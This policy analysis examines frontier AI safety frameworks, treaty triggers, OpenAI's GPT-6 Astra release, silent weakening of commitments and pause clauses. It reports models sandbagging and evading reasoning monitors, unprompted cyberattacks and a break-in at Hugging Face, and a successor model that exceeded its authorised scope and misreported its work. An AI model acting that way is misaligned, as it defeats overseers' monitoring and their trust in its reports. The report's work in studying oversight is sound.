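States could write the same standard into a treaty. A government would have to act when a developer could not show that its model was below the threshold, without waiting for proof that the model was above it. The duty would begin early, which is valuable when the harm would be irreversible. It would also suit current testing, since an easy test can sometimes show that a model is harmless but seldom that it is dangerous.

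A developer's doubt about whether a model has reached a tier is harder to verify than a test score. At present the developer decides how much doubt is enough to trigger the tier's safeguards, and two companies with identical results could reach opposite conclusions. A treaty that required expensive safeguards whenever a developer admitted doubt would also discourage companies from admitting it. A developer that tested thoroughly and reported its uncertainty would have to add safeguards that it could have avoided by testing lightly and declaring itself confident. If other governments could raise doubts too, they might do so to delay a rival.

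The standard may also cover too many models. If models reach the maximum scores on the best tests, no frontier developer will be able to rule out that its model has crossed the threshold, and the tier will apply to all frontier models whether or not they are dangerous. This may be tolerable if the tier requires better security, but it is much harder to defend if the tier requires a pause.

Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model reaching a threshold would help persuade other developers and governments to act. It says this mostly did not happen, partly because its internal uncertainty made a "weak external case" for joint action. Governments are unlikely to accept a costly new rule just because one company is unsure about its model.

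Under a treaty, governments would have accepted the rule before a doubtful case arose. They could also take the decision away from the developer by applying the tier until the developer convinced an outside body that the model was below the threshold. Poor testing would then count against the developer. The outside body would still have to judge how much evidence was enough, but unlike the developer, it would not be judging its own product.

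### Triggers that outsiders can observe

States could avoid some of this uncertainty by choosing a trigger that requires less judgement, such as the computing power used in training. The conditional AI safety treaty and the MIRI draft both use this trigger. A compute threshold applies before anyone has tested the finished model, so a developer cannot avoid it by testing badly.

Such a threshold is weak because computing power is only a rough guide to danger. A small model trained on specialised data might have a harmful ability and stay below the limit, while evaluators might have to examine many large models that are harmless. Dangerous models are more likely to be missed as algorithms improve and as developers enhance models after the initial training, which Bengio and colleagues found to be a growing source of gains in ability. For example, a developer can refine a model for particular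 tasks or let it use more computing power when it answers, and a measure of the computing power used in initial training does not include either. The Frontier Model Forum considers compute thresholds at best a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely.

A second option is for government institutes to run their own tests on a fixed set of tasks, such as breaking into a practice network or completing software projects that take a skilled person a day. The treaty could state the score at which a duty begins, so every party would know in advance what counted. The developer would no longer control the result, but only if the institute had a version of the model that had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

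The institute's tests would have most of the same problems as the developers' tests. Models would reach the top scores on its tasks, and might recognise them. If the tasks became public, a developer could train a model to do well on them, or to fail. Replacing the tasks regularly would help, but the parties would then have to agree that the new ones were as difficult as the old. Bengio and colleagues describe AI abilities as "jagged", since leading systems do well at some difficult tasks and fail at simpler ones. A score on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to a closely related danger. An institute can test only the models it knows about, and it may not know about those a company keeps for internal use.

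Incidents are the easiest trigger to recognise. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, nobody had to estimate from a test whether OpenAI's models could attack another company. A treaty could require the home state to order a review or restrict a model's use whenever it caused serious harm or escaped its controls.

A duty triggered by an incident takes effect only after the incident, which is too late for some dangers. A state can tighten the rules after a break-in at a software company, but the first incident involving a biological weapon could be the catastrophe that the tier was meant to prevent. A year without incidents is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has yet tried to use. Outsiders may also see the damage without knowing which model caused it, and they may never hear of an incident that stays inside a company.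 Developers would have a reason to conceal such incidents if they automatically triggered new duties.

These triggers miss different cases, so a treaty could use them together. A developer whose training run exceeded a set amount of compute would have to submit the model to an institute. The institute's tests would decide clear cases, and in doubtful ones the tier would apply until the developer satisfied the outside body that it should not. An incident would start a review whatever the model's size. The main gap would be a small model that gained a dangerous ability through later training, because its developer would not have to submit it to anyone until something went wrong.

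## Whether developers took the promised steps when a tier was reached

Since 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each announced that a model had reached one of their tiers or alert thresholds, or that they could not rule it out, and each time they also announced a response. Governments that wanted to rely on these frameworks would need to know whether the developer responded as its framework required, and on time. The fullest evidence concerns GPT-6 Astra, which in September 2026 became the first model in OpenAI's highest tier.

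### Tiers reached before Astra

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 standards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could not rule out that the model had reached CBRN-3, its threshold for models that could help people with basic training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Version 2.2 of its policy therefore required both the deployment and security standards, and Anthropic applied them.

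Anthropic made the security standard easier to meet on 14 May, eight days before it had to meet it. Until then, the standard had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic's list of revisions records that the standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders of any kind, or any insider whom a state had compromised. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The company kept its promise as it stood on 22 May, but a state bound by a treaty could not have narrowed the standard on its own a week before having to meet it.

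OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks, even without safeguards. In June it described how it was preparing for models that might reach the High level in biology. In July, as a precaution, it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, as having reached that level. It first treated a model as High for cyberattacks, also as a precaution, in February 2026, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, which writes software.

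| Date | Finding | What the framework called for | What the developer reported doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro passes the alert threshold for cyberattacks | Preparation before the model reaches the Critical Capability Level | Tested more often and sped up work on safeguards |
| May 2025 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 may have reached CBRN-3 | ASL-3 deployment and security standards | Activated both |
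| July 2025 | OpenAI: ChatGPT agent may be High in biology | Safeguards against misuse before release, and stronger security | Added refusals, filters and monitoring |
| February 2026 | OpenAI: GPT-5.3-Codex may be High in cyberattacks | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use | Added safeguards against misuse; the rest is in dispute |
| February 2026 | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.6 is below AI R&D-4, with some doubt | No further step | Published a report on the risk of sabotage |

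Anthropic went beyond its policy when it published a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. When it launched the earlier Claude Opus 4.5, it had promised to write such a report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report because it did not want to rely only on its own judgement that the model was below the threshold.

### Late and disputed steps

Anthropic itself reported the clearest breaches. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests had also left out basic methods for bringing out a model's full ability, such as asking it to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. The company had also changed its tests of autonomous work without first amending the policy, as one reading of the policy required. Anthropic judged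 that these lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between tests to six months.

Other developers have been late with documents. xAI published a draft framework in February 2025 and promised a final version within three months, but it missed that deadline and adopted one in August. It also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report, which followed in August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but delayed its model card by about three weeks, explaining that the first release had been experimental. None of this shows that a company ignored a tier. However, Google reports alert-threshold results in its model cards, so a late card can delay a warning.

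The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex is harder to settle. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged in February 2026 that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards its framework required at the High level for cyberattacks. These safeguards guard against misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions that nobody asked for. OpenAI disputed the allegation because it read the framework as requiring them only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It did not think GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

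The text gives each side some support. OpenAI's table lists each level's risks in one column and the required responses in the next. The responses include High-standard safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. Autonomy appears in the risk column, in a warning that a model with both abilities might get around the company's own controls. The Midas Project's reading is more natural. But the requirement applies to large-scale use inside OpenAI, so the public release alone could not have breached it. Outsiders do not know how widely OpenAI's staff used the model or what safeguards applied, so the complaint remains an allegation.

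In August 2026, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement-learning runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It also tested its safeguards retrospectively and concluded that those on its public products would have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had therefore guarded its customers' use of its models better than some of its own testing. This shows why safeguards for internal use matter, though it does not prove a breach in February.

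A second complaint followed Astra's release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the Midas Project's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including one for loss of control, and had not done so. OpenAI published long sections on Astra's alignment and on how well people can monitor it, and the dispute may depend on whether these amount to the promised assessment. This is also a watchdog's allegation rather than a regulator's finding.

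### Astra's 27 days from doubt to release

OpenAI took its first precautions with Astra before it knew whether the model had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. On the night of 6 August 2026, after several days of tests, it concluded that it could not rule this out, and it announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company began moving work on its most capable models into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools. It also strengthened the protection of the model's weights, monitored every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, the assessment was preliminary and OpenAI had not yet classified Astra as Critical.

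By 18 August some training and testing met the new requirements, but a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI prioritized moving safety and alignment work into the new environments. On 28 August it restarted its largest reinforcement-learning run, which was meant for future versions of Astra, while holding back some smaller experiments. It classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began the release on 3 September.

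OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the tests behind the classification. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating system and asked it to find and exploit unknown flaws. They supervised the work for safety but offered no ideas. After 29 hours Astra had broken out of the protections in a copy of the browser that lacked some of the official release's defences, and after another 12 hours it had adapted the attack to the official release. It also found a way, within 12 hours, to give an ordinary user's account full control of the operating system.

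Irregular, a security company, obtained more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model. But Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target, and it solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group. OpenAI's threshold for the Critical label refers to hardened systems, so OpenAI could have cited this result to avoid the label. It chose the label even though doing so brought delays and restrictions.

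### What the framework required for Astra

| What the 2025 framework asks | What OpenAI did | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Begin work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold | Announced stricter controls 25 days before the classification | The dates of the announcements |
| Update the framework before any model becomes Critical (an expectation) | Announced a rewrite, but classified and released Astra under the 2025 text | The published texts |
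| Halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified Critical-standard safeguards and security | Paused work that did not meet its new controls and continued some other work | Little, without a published Critical standard |
| Sufficiently reduce the risk during development | Isolated systems, encrypted weights, monitored the model and tested its alignment before internal use | General descriptions |
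| Sufficiently reduce the risk before release | Trained refusals, added filters and monitoring, and restricted cyber functions | Some results from outside testers |
| Have the Safety Advisory Group review the evidence and the leadership decide | Followed this procedure, by its own account | Only a summary, because the reports are internal |
| Publish test results, safeguards and the reasons for release | Published a system card on the day of release | The card, which omits sensitive details |

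The requirement to halt development is the most important and the hardest to assess. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would "slow down" Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required. But the framework uses the word "halt" for the Critical level, and some work on Astra continued in August under the new controls.

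It is difficult to call this a breach under the text. The halt applies to a model that has reached the Critical level, and until 1 September OpenAI said only that it could not rule this out. The halt also lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI did not have to halt anything if it had specified them by 1 September.

If doubt had been enough, as under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the halt would have begun on 7 August, and OpenAI could have continued only if the controls it announced that day met a Critical standard. Outsiders cannot tell whether they did. The framework's appendix gives examples of safeguards for the High level but none for Critical, and OpenAI's August and September announcements list Astra's controls without stating the standard they had to meet. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, called even the High standard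 "super vague" and objected that OpenAI had not made clear how much assurance would be enough.

An updated framework might have filled this gap. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the update only after it began to suspect that Astra had reached that level, and it released the model under the old version. This was not a breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation, not a promise. But the company's leaders decided whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient without any published description of what would be sufficient at that level.

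### Whether Astra's safeguards were sufficient

The restriction on cyber functions took effect, and customers could notice it. Astra completed 2.4 percent of test tasks that asked for a working demonstration of how to exploit a flaw when used with standard access, compared with 92 percent under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted people who defend computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI had warned the safeguards might also slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

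Astra also resisted misuse better than its predecessor, Sol. OpenAI tested both models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Astra refused 91.5 percent of those that sought help with cyberattacks, while Sol refused 59 percent. Filters and monitors outside the model would have to catch the remaining 8.5 percent. OpenAI's automated searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with attacks, and the company says it has countered them. Four outside firms, which had more access than ordinary users, found no jailbreaks serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria.

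The protection against Astra taking harmful actions on its own is less certain. OpenAI uses software that monitors the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. In one experiment, testers told Astra to answer questions about dangerous knowledge incorrectly and hide that the errors were deliberate. A monitor given only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of Astra's deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of Sol's. When testers told Astra to attack a decoy target, a monitor given both its reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack.

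OpenAI reported that, without such instructions, Sol tried to reach the decoy targets in 56 percent of tests in which it had been given a different task, while Astra never did. This result is reassuring only if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that a lack of observed failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

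The 2025 framework suggested that if a model could hide its abilities, OpenAI should either find a way to bring them out or assume the highest plausible score. In Astra's biology tests, OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, which produces a cautious estimate but would not reveal answers the model deliberately got wrong. OpenAI admits that it probably could not catch such behaviour reliably. Its decision to release Astra therefore depended heavily on evidence that the model seldom tries to deceive.

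The UK's AI Security Institute had limited time before the release and did not complete its tests of how well people can monitor Astra when it works as an agent. It found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra would succeed. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date. After the release, however, the institute found that Astra departed from its intended behaviour more often than two earlier models and carried out far more unprompted cyberattacks in simulations, according to Axadle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*. The institute and OpenAI may have reached different results because they ran different tests.

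OpenAI did refuse to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short on staying within its authorised scope and on accurately telling users what work it had done. The safety standard can therefore stop a release, but OpenAI both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it.

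### Which steps outsiders can confirm

Developers have mostly taken the steps that outsiders can see, such as announcing that a model reached a tier, adding filters, restricting some functions and publishing reports. Customers, journalists and rivals would soon notice if a company skipped one of these. Late or disputed steps have more often involved safeguards inside the company or documents with deadlines.

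Outsiders have little independent evidence about the internal steps. Only OpenAI knows which Astra workloads it paused, when each one resumed, and whether each met the new requirements first. The system card gives only a summary of the internal report on safeguards. In the framework, OpenAI promises outside testing only in some circumstances, and outside testing of a model's abilities only "when available and feasible". Employees can report possible violations, but OpenAI investigates those reports itself.

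A decision that a model has not reached a tier is even harder to check. OpenAI placed Astra below the High level for AI self-improvement and considered its score of 78 percent on one test too low for that level. The test was based on 41 real bugs from the company's own research, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the test because it was built from OpenAI's internal experiments.

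In August 2026, Anthropic similarly concluded in a 186-page report that it would not have to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). To check this conclusion, an outsider would have to assess both the safeguards and whether Anthropic was following them.

The known cases may also make developers' record look better than it is, because companies chose to announce most of them. If a developer wrongly decides that a model is below a threshold, never tests it properly, or does not announce that it reached the threshold, the public may never learn that the developer should have taken further steps.

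States could get better evidence by requiring developers to record each step as they take it. A developer could give an inspector a dated copy of its safeguard standard, a list of the work it had paused, and a log of when each project restarted. The inspector could then check the order of events without judging how dangerous the model was. In Astra's case, such records could have shown whether OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards before it restarted its largest training run on 28 August.

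## How the commitments were rewritten

An inspector who compares a developer's conduct with its framework has to know which version to use. A company can amend its framework whenever its leaders agree, so it may keep every promise in the current text while promising less than it did a year earlier. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measures how often developers weaken their commitments and how much of that weakening they disclose to readers.

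### How the study traced changes

Louis Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected every public version of twelve developers' frameworks, except three that could not be retrieved. Seven developers had published more than one version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them. Zhu counted any statement that the developer itself would do something as a commitment, even a weakly worded one such as "we may consult experts".

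A change to a commitment was material if it affected what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds, what the company will disclose, or what must happen as a result. Rewording a commitment without changing its force did not count.

Zhu then read the company's own account of each revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and sorted the material changes into three groups. A change was announced if someone who read only that account would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It was partially announced if the account mentioned the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not how it had changed. It was silent if the account did not mention it even in general terms. There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

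- **Strict rate** = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- **Lenient rate** = silent ÷ all material changes

Microsoft made 21 material changes to its framework in February 2026. It announced three, partially announced five and did not announce 13. The share of unannounced changes is 86% if partial announcements count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 62% if they do not (the lenient rate). In one of the partially announced changes, Microsoft went from promising to discuss improvements to the framework every six months to promising to do so at least every twelve. It mentioned "adjusting" this interval in its changelog but did not say that the interval had doubled.

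### What developers changed and what they disclosed

Developers published an account of the changes with eight of the twelve revisions. xAI made the other four and published no account, so the rates cover only the 392 material changes in the eight revisions that had one.

| Type of change | Number | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% | 33% |
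| Strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |
| New commitment | 151 | 62% | 27% |
| All | 392 | 64% | 30% |

Developers were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one on the strict reading, but the gap on the lenient reading is so small that it could easily be chance. They therefore mentioned both kinds of change about equally often, though they were vaguer about the weakenings.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them, or moved them to another document or a non-binding section. The share falls to just under half if the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes. Neither figure measures how much safety was gained or lost, because a promise to halt training counts the same as a promise to publish a summary.

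Long explanations did not make the changes much clearer. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 of its policy ran to more than 14,000 words, but 58 of the 86 material changes still counted as silent on the strict reading. Accounts that listed more separate changes tended to be clearer, although eight revisions are too few to be sure. The clearest record was a marked-up copy showing every edit. Anthropic published one for version 3.1, which showed all five material changes, including two that the company's written notes had not made clear. Anthropic lists such copies for several small revisions but not for version 3.0, its largest.

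The study has important limits. Zhu wrote the coding rules, and no other person coded the changes independently. Claude models did the first round of coding and the later checks, and their developer, Anthropic, is one of the companies in the study. The models' codes mostly matched on whether a commitment had become weaker, but matched less often on whether the company had announced the change fully or only in part. The lenient rate depends heavily on judgement, since it fell from 53% to 30% when Zhu reviewed the disputed cases, while the strict rate moved only from 67% to 64%. Zhu also had no comparable figures from other industries, and warns that silence does not prove that a company meant to hide anything.

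### Four changes at Anthropic

Anthropic explains its revisions more fully than most developers, so its changelog is a good place to examine the reasons for them.

| Date | What Anthropic dropped | What replaced it | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A sixfold safety margin in its tests | Informal estimates of how further training would change a model's abilities | Testing was not mature enough to show how large the margin should be |
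| March 2025 | A promise to define the tests for the next level before it had models at that level | A promise to reconsider all thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards | Capability thresholds do not fall naturally into levels |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 protection against some sophisticated insiders | A standard that excludes all sophisticated insiders and any insider compromised by a state | The threats at this level depend little on theft by employees |
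| February 2026 | Fixed safeguard levels for future models | Recommendations on what a developer should be able to argue about the risk | Lists of controls were too rigid |

The reason for dropping the margin is partly convincing, because a precise figure that nobody can justify may give false confidence. But a company that doesn't know how large a margin it needs could also choose a bigger one, and Anthropic chose to have no fixed margin. The March 2025 change removed a deadline for working out how to recognise the next level.

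Anthropic gave a more detailed reason for the change to its security standard. It said the biological danger at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which a widely shared jailbreak was more likely to cause than a theft. It added that few employees could steal a model. For automated research, the company was mainly worried about AI systems sabotaging its work from inside, which does not require stealing the weights. This is a real argument about risk, but the point about jailbreaks also applies to theft by outsiders, and Anthropic kept its protection against that.

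Anthropic had never finished describing ASL-4, so its February 2026 rewrite had few written safeguards to delete. The main loss was the obligation to finish writing them. The rewrite also removed the company's unilateral commitment to pause.

Later revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July it narrowed its promise to share complete Risk Reports from all staff with regular security clearance to at least 200 employees. It said some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely as the company grew.

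Anthropic's changelog omits some changes. In 2023 the company committed to pause scaling its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not comply with the safety procedures for their level. In the 2024 text, it said it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account and classed it as a silent weakening. The size of the change is debatable, because version 2.2 of the policy still required a pause in training if substitute safeguards were inadequate. But in the 2024 changelog Anthropic said it was maintaining its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, so readers had little reason to look for a difference.

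### Changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its first framework, OpenAI promised to keep enabling outside research and government access when it released models. The April 2025 version has only a clause that leaves third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. According to Zhu, none of the twelve items in its changelog mentions this change.

The first framework also promised that qualified, independent third parties would audit OpenAI's test results. The 2025 revision replaced this with outside evaluation when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new wording "weaker but more honest", on the grounds that OpenAI had ignored the old promise. If that is right, the change made little practical difference, but it removed a promise that critics could have cited against the company. The revision also added safeguards against misaligned models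 inside the company, a danger that the first framework had covered in one sentence.

Google DeepMind removed a number from one of its thresholds for automated research. Version 2.0 of its framework referred to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Version 3.0 referred only to substantial acceleration from "historical rates". The company said it had "sharpened" its definitions, but the older wording was easier for an outsider to apply.

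Google DeepMind's next revision, in 2026, strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. When the company described the changes, it clearly identified eight of the ten it had strengthened but none of the six it had weakened. These numbers are small, but they show how readers can get too favourable a picture even of a revision that is mostly an improvement.

### Learning or erosion

Developers see these rewrites as corrections based on experience. Nobody had written such a framework before 2023, so some early rules were bound to be wrong. Anthropic found, for example, that testing every three months led its teams to run tests often rather than improve them. The company also reports that the policy worked as intended in one respect, because having to meet the ASL-3 standard pushed it to build better filters against dangerous requests.

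Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, largely accept this defence of the 2026 rewrite. They first reacted negatively, but came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to retain commitments it would not follow. The company had weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards in future but had not lowered its existing ones. They also note, as Anthropic had, that reaching a higher threshold under the old policy would have required very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had reached it. A looser rule might therefore produce more candid reports. Holden Karnofsky, who had made the case for if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on the new version.

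The other view is that developers weaken their commitments as these become harder to keep. An exception in Anthropic's policy grew in this way. According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 version let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to any case in which another developer was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will use Anthropic's latest rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding anything in return.

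The share of changes that weakened commitments can't settle whether developers were honestly learning or avoiding a burden, because if their first drafts were too ambitious, honest learning would also consist mostly of loosening. Timing is better evidence, since a company trying to avoid a burden has more reason to wait until a rule is about to impose it than a company correcting a mistake. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first had to meet it. In February 2026, it replaced its lower threshold for automated research two weeks after reporting growing doubt about whether a model was still below it, and it no longer promises the written safety case that the old threshold required.

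These two changes look more like erosion than the longer interval between tests does, because they removed requirements that were about to apply. The timing does not prove erosion, however. Companies often discover a rule's flaws when they first try to apply it, and Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

An outsider could test whether a rewrite reflected learning or erosion by applying the old text to a new model. If the old text would have required nothing more than the new one, the rewrite did not reduce safety in that case. If it would have required a safeguard that the company never added, the company should be able to show that the safeguard was unnecessary or that another measure did the same job. Internal records would also help, especially if they show who proposed a change, when, and how burdensome they thought the old rule would be. A company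 that was learning should need fewer corrections to the same rule over time, while erosion would continue as models approached each new threshold.

It is easier to believe that a company rewrote its commitments because it learned something when the changes make its work slower or more expensive. OpenAI says that since the break-in at Hugging Face it has required safety cases and stronger evidence, and that these requirements slow its releases. One test of its pending framework rewrite will be whether the new text makes these practices binding or leaves OpenAI free to drop them.

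### An amendment rule for a treaty

States that adopted tiers would have to decide who may change them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company must publish the new text by the day it takes effect, but need not publish it earlier. A treaty that only required each developer to follow its own framework would leave this power with the developers. If each government could change the thresholds for its own developers, it would be similarly tempted to relax them when a leading national company was about to reach one.

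The parties would therefore need to amend thresholds together, even if they put them in technical annexes amendable without a new treaty. The voting rule matters because some changes will be urgent and others self-serving. If loosening a threshold required the consent of both the United States and China, neither could exempt its own companies alone, but either could block the correction of a faulty threshold. Tightening could be easier, perhaps by majority vote, but states might use that to burden a rival's developers. To limit this, a tighter threshold could lapse after a few months unless the parties confirmed it under the voting rule for loosening.

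Developers' proposals for common limits raise the same issue. In a post on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman wrote that limits on how intelligent AI systems may become "can increase over time" as confidence in safety measures grows. Under a treaty, someone would have to decide when that confidence was high enough, and the decision should not belong to the company waiting to exceed the limit.

A notice period would deal with last-minute changes. With 90 days' notice, Anthropic's revision of 14 May 2025 would have taken effect on 12 August. The company would have had to release Claude Opus 4 under the older security standard or wait. The treaty could exempt urgent changes that make commitments stricter.

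A record of changes should let an outsider see what each amendment did. Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens that commitment. California already requires developers to explain revisions, but this duty is weaker because a company can give reasons for a group of changes without identifying each one. A marked-up copy makes it harder to leave out a change, though readers still have to work out which edits matter.

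Old versions also have to remain available. In March 2025 Meta replaced its framework with a file that had the same version number but no longer covered models that only matched the abilities of the most advanced ones. Anthropic has withdrawn three earlier versions of a separate compliance document, so readers cannot check its list of changes against them. A treaty body could prevent both problems by keeping a dated public copy of every version and giving changes no effect until the new text was archived.

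## Whether a duty to pause survives competition

A pause is the strictest response in a safety framework and the one that rivals can most easily exploit. A developer can still sell a model after adding filters to it, but stopping training gives competitors time to catch up. Anthropic cited this problem in February 2026 when it withdrew its promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind. OpenAI nevertheless stopped parts of its training several times later that year without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

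### How Anthropic's promise became conditional

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before its safeguards were ready. The promise always had an exception for careless rivals, and the second version of the policy widened it. If Anthropic used the exception to lower its safeguards, it would also make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the danger. Williams and Freund conclude that all the old commitments were conditional in principle. But Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding and did not correct people who understood it that way.

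Anthropic's earlier policy started with strong safeguards, which the company could relax if a rival was careless. The 2026 policy starts with more modest safeguards and requires the company to strengthen them if its rivals are careful or far behind. The new policy therefore requires less of Anthropic than the old one did when the company knows little about its rivals.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem, in which each developer's best choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace. The developer that paused would also no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

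Williams and Freund agree that the problem is real. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and fall behind, keep it but use the exception, or drop it and explain why. They prefer the last, partly because relying on the exception would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They had also doubted that Anthropic would ever pause.

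They nevertheless see a drawback to dropping the promise. A company that breaks a public promise to pause attracts scrutiny and perhaps the attention of regulators, so the promise made it riskier for Anthropic to release an unsafe model. Because a real pause is expensive, it would also have been a believable warning, and it might have moved governments to act. They expect a much weaker reaction to a report in which Anthropic concludes that the risk is too high and then justifies going ahead. If competition is the obstacle, they add, Anthropic should press harder for regulation that binds everyone.

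Anthropic's argument also depends on the company being more careful than those that would overtake it. Any developer can believe this about itself, and if they all do, each has a reason to continue and none of them pauses.

### The three scenarios

An appendix to the policy sets out what Anthropic will do in three scenarios that depend on its competitors. The wording of the scenarios did not change between February and July 2026.

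| Scenario | Evidence required | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay development and deployment as needed until it has one or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
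| Competitors have strong safety measures | Strong evidence that all competitors that have developed, or will soon develop, a highly capable frontier model can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed these competitors' overall risk reduction for its own highly capable models, as far as it can tell, and to delay as needed until it can |
| General upleveling | Strong evidence that a competitor has a safeguard that reduces the main risks significantly better than Anthropic's own, and that Anthropic could adopt at no greater cost or effort | To make a significant effort to match or exceed that standard, but not necessarily to delay |

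"Highly capable" here means only a model that has passed Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which Williams and Freund call a very high bar. A model might help a team design a new biological weapon without being able to speed up AI research enough to pass that threshold. Neither of the first two scenarios would then apply, and Anthropic would have no obligation to delay.

These scenarios seem unlikely ever to apply. In the first, Anthropic would need clear evidence about models that its competitors have not released and may be keeping secret. Even then, its duty to delay would end once a rival caught up, whether or not the safeguards were ready. In the second, Anthropic is released from the duty if even one competitor is careless, or so secretive that nobody can assess its safeguards. If every developer adopted this clause, each could wait for proof that the others had already acted.

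The two scenarios also omit the case that most worries people who fear a race, in which Anthropic is level with a rival that has weak safeguards. Anthropic would then have no significant lead, and not all of its competitors would have strong protections.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies and will have to use its judgement. It hopes the commitments will help developers avoid an accidental race, provided the developers invest in showing one another that they are careful. In April 2026 it added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and called this mostly a clarification. The addition makes a pause easier to imagine, but an outsider could not accuse Anthropic of breaking this commitment if it decided not to pause.

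### OpenAI's clause and the problem with marginal risk

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 also has a competitor clause. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm the release and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

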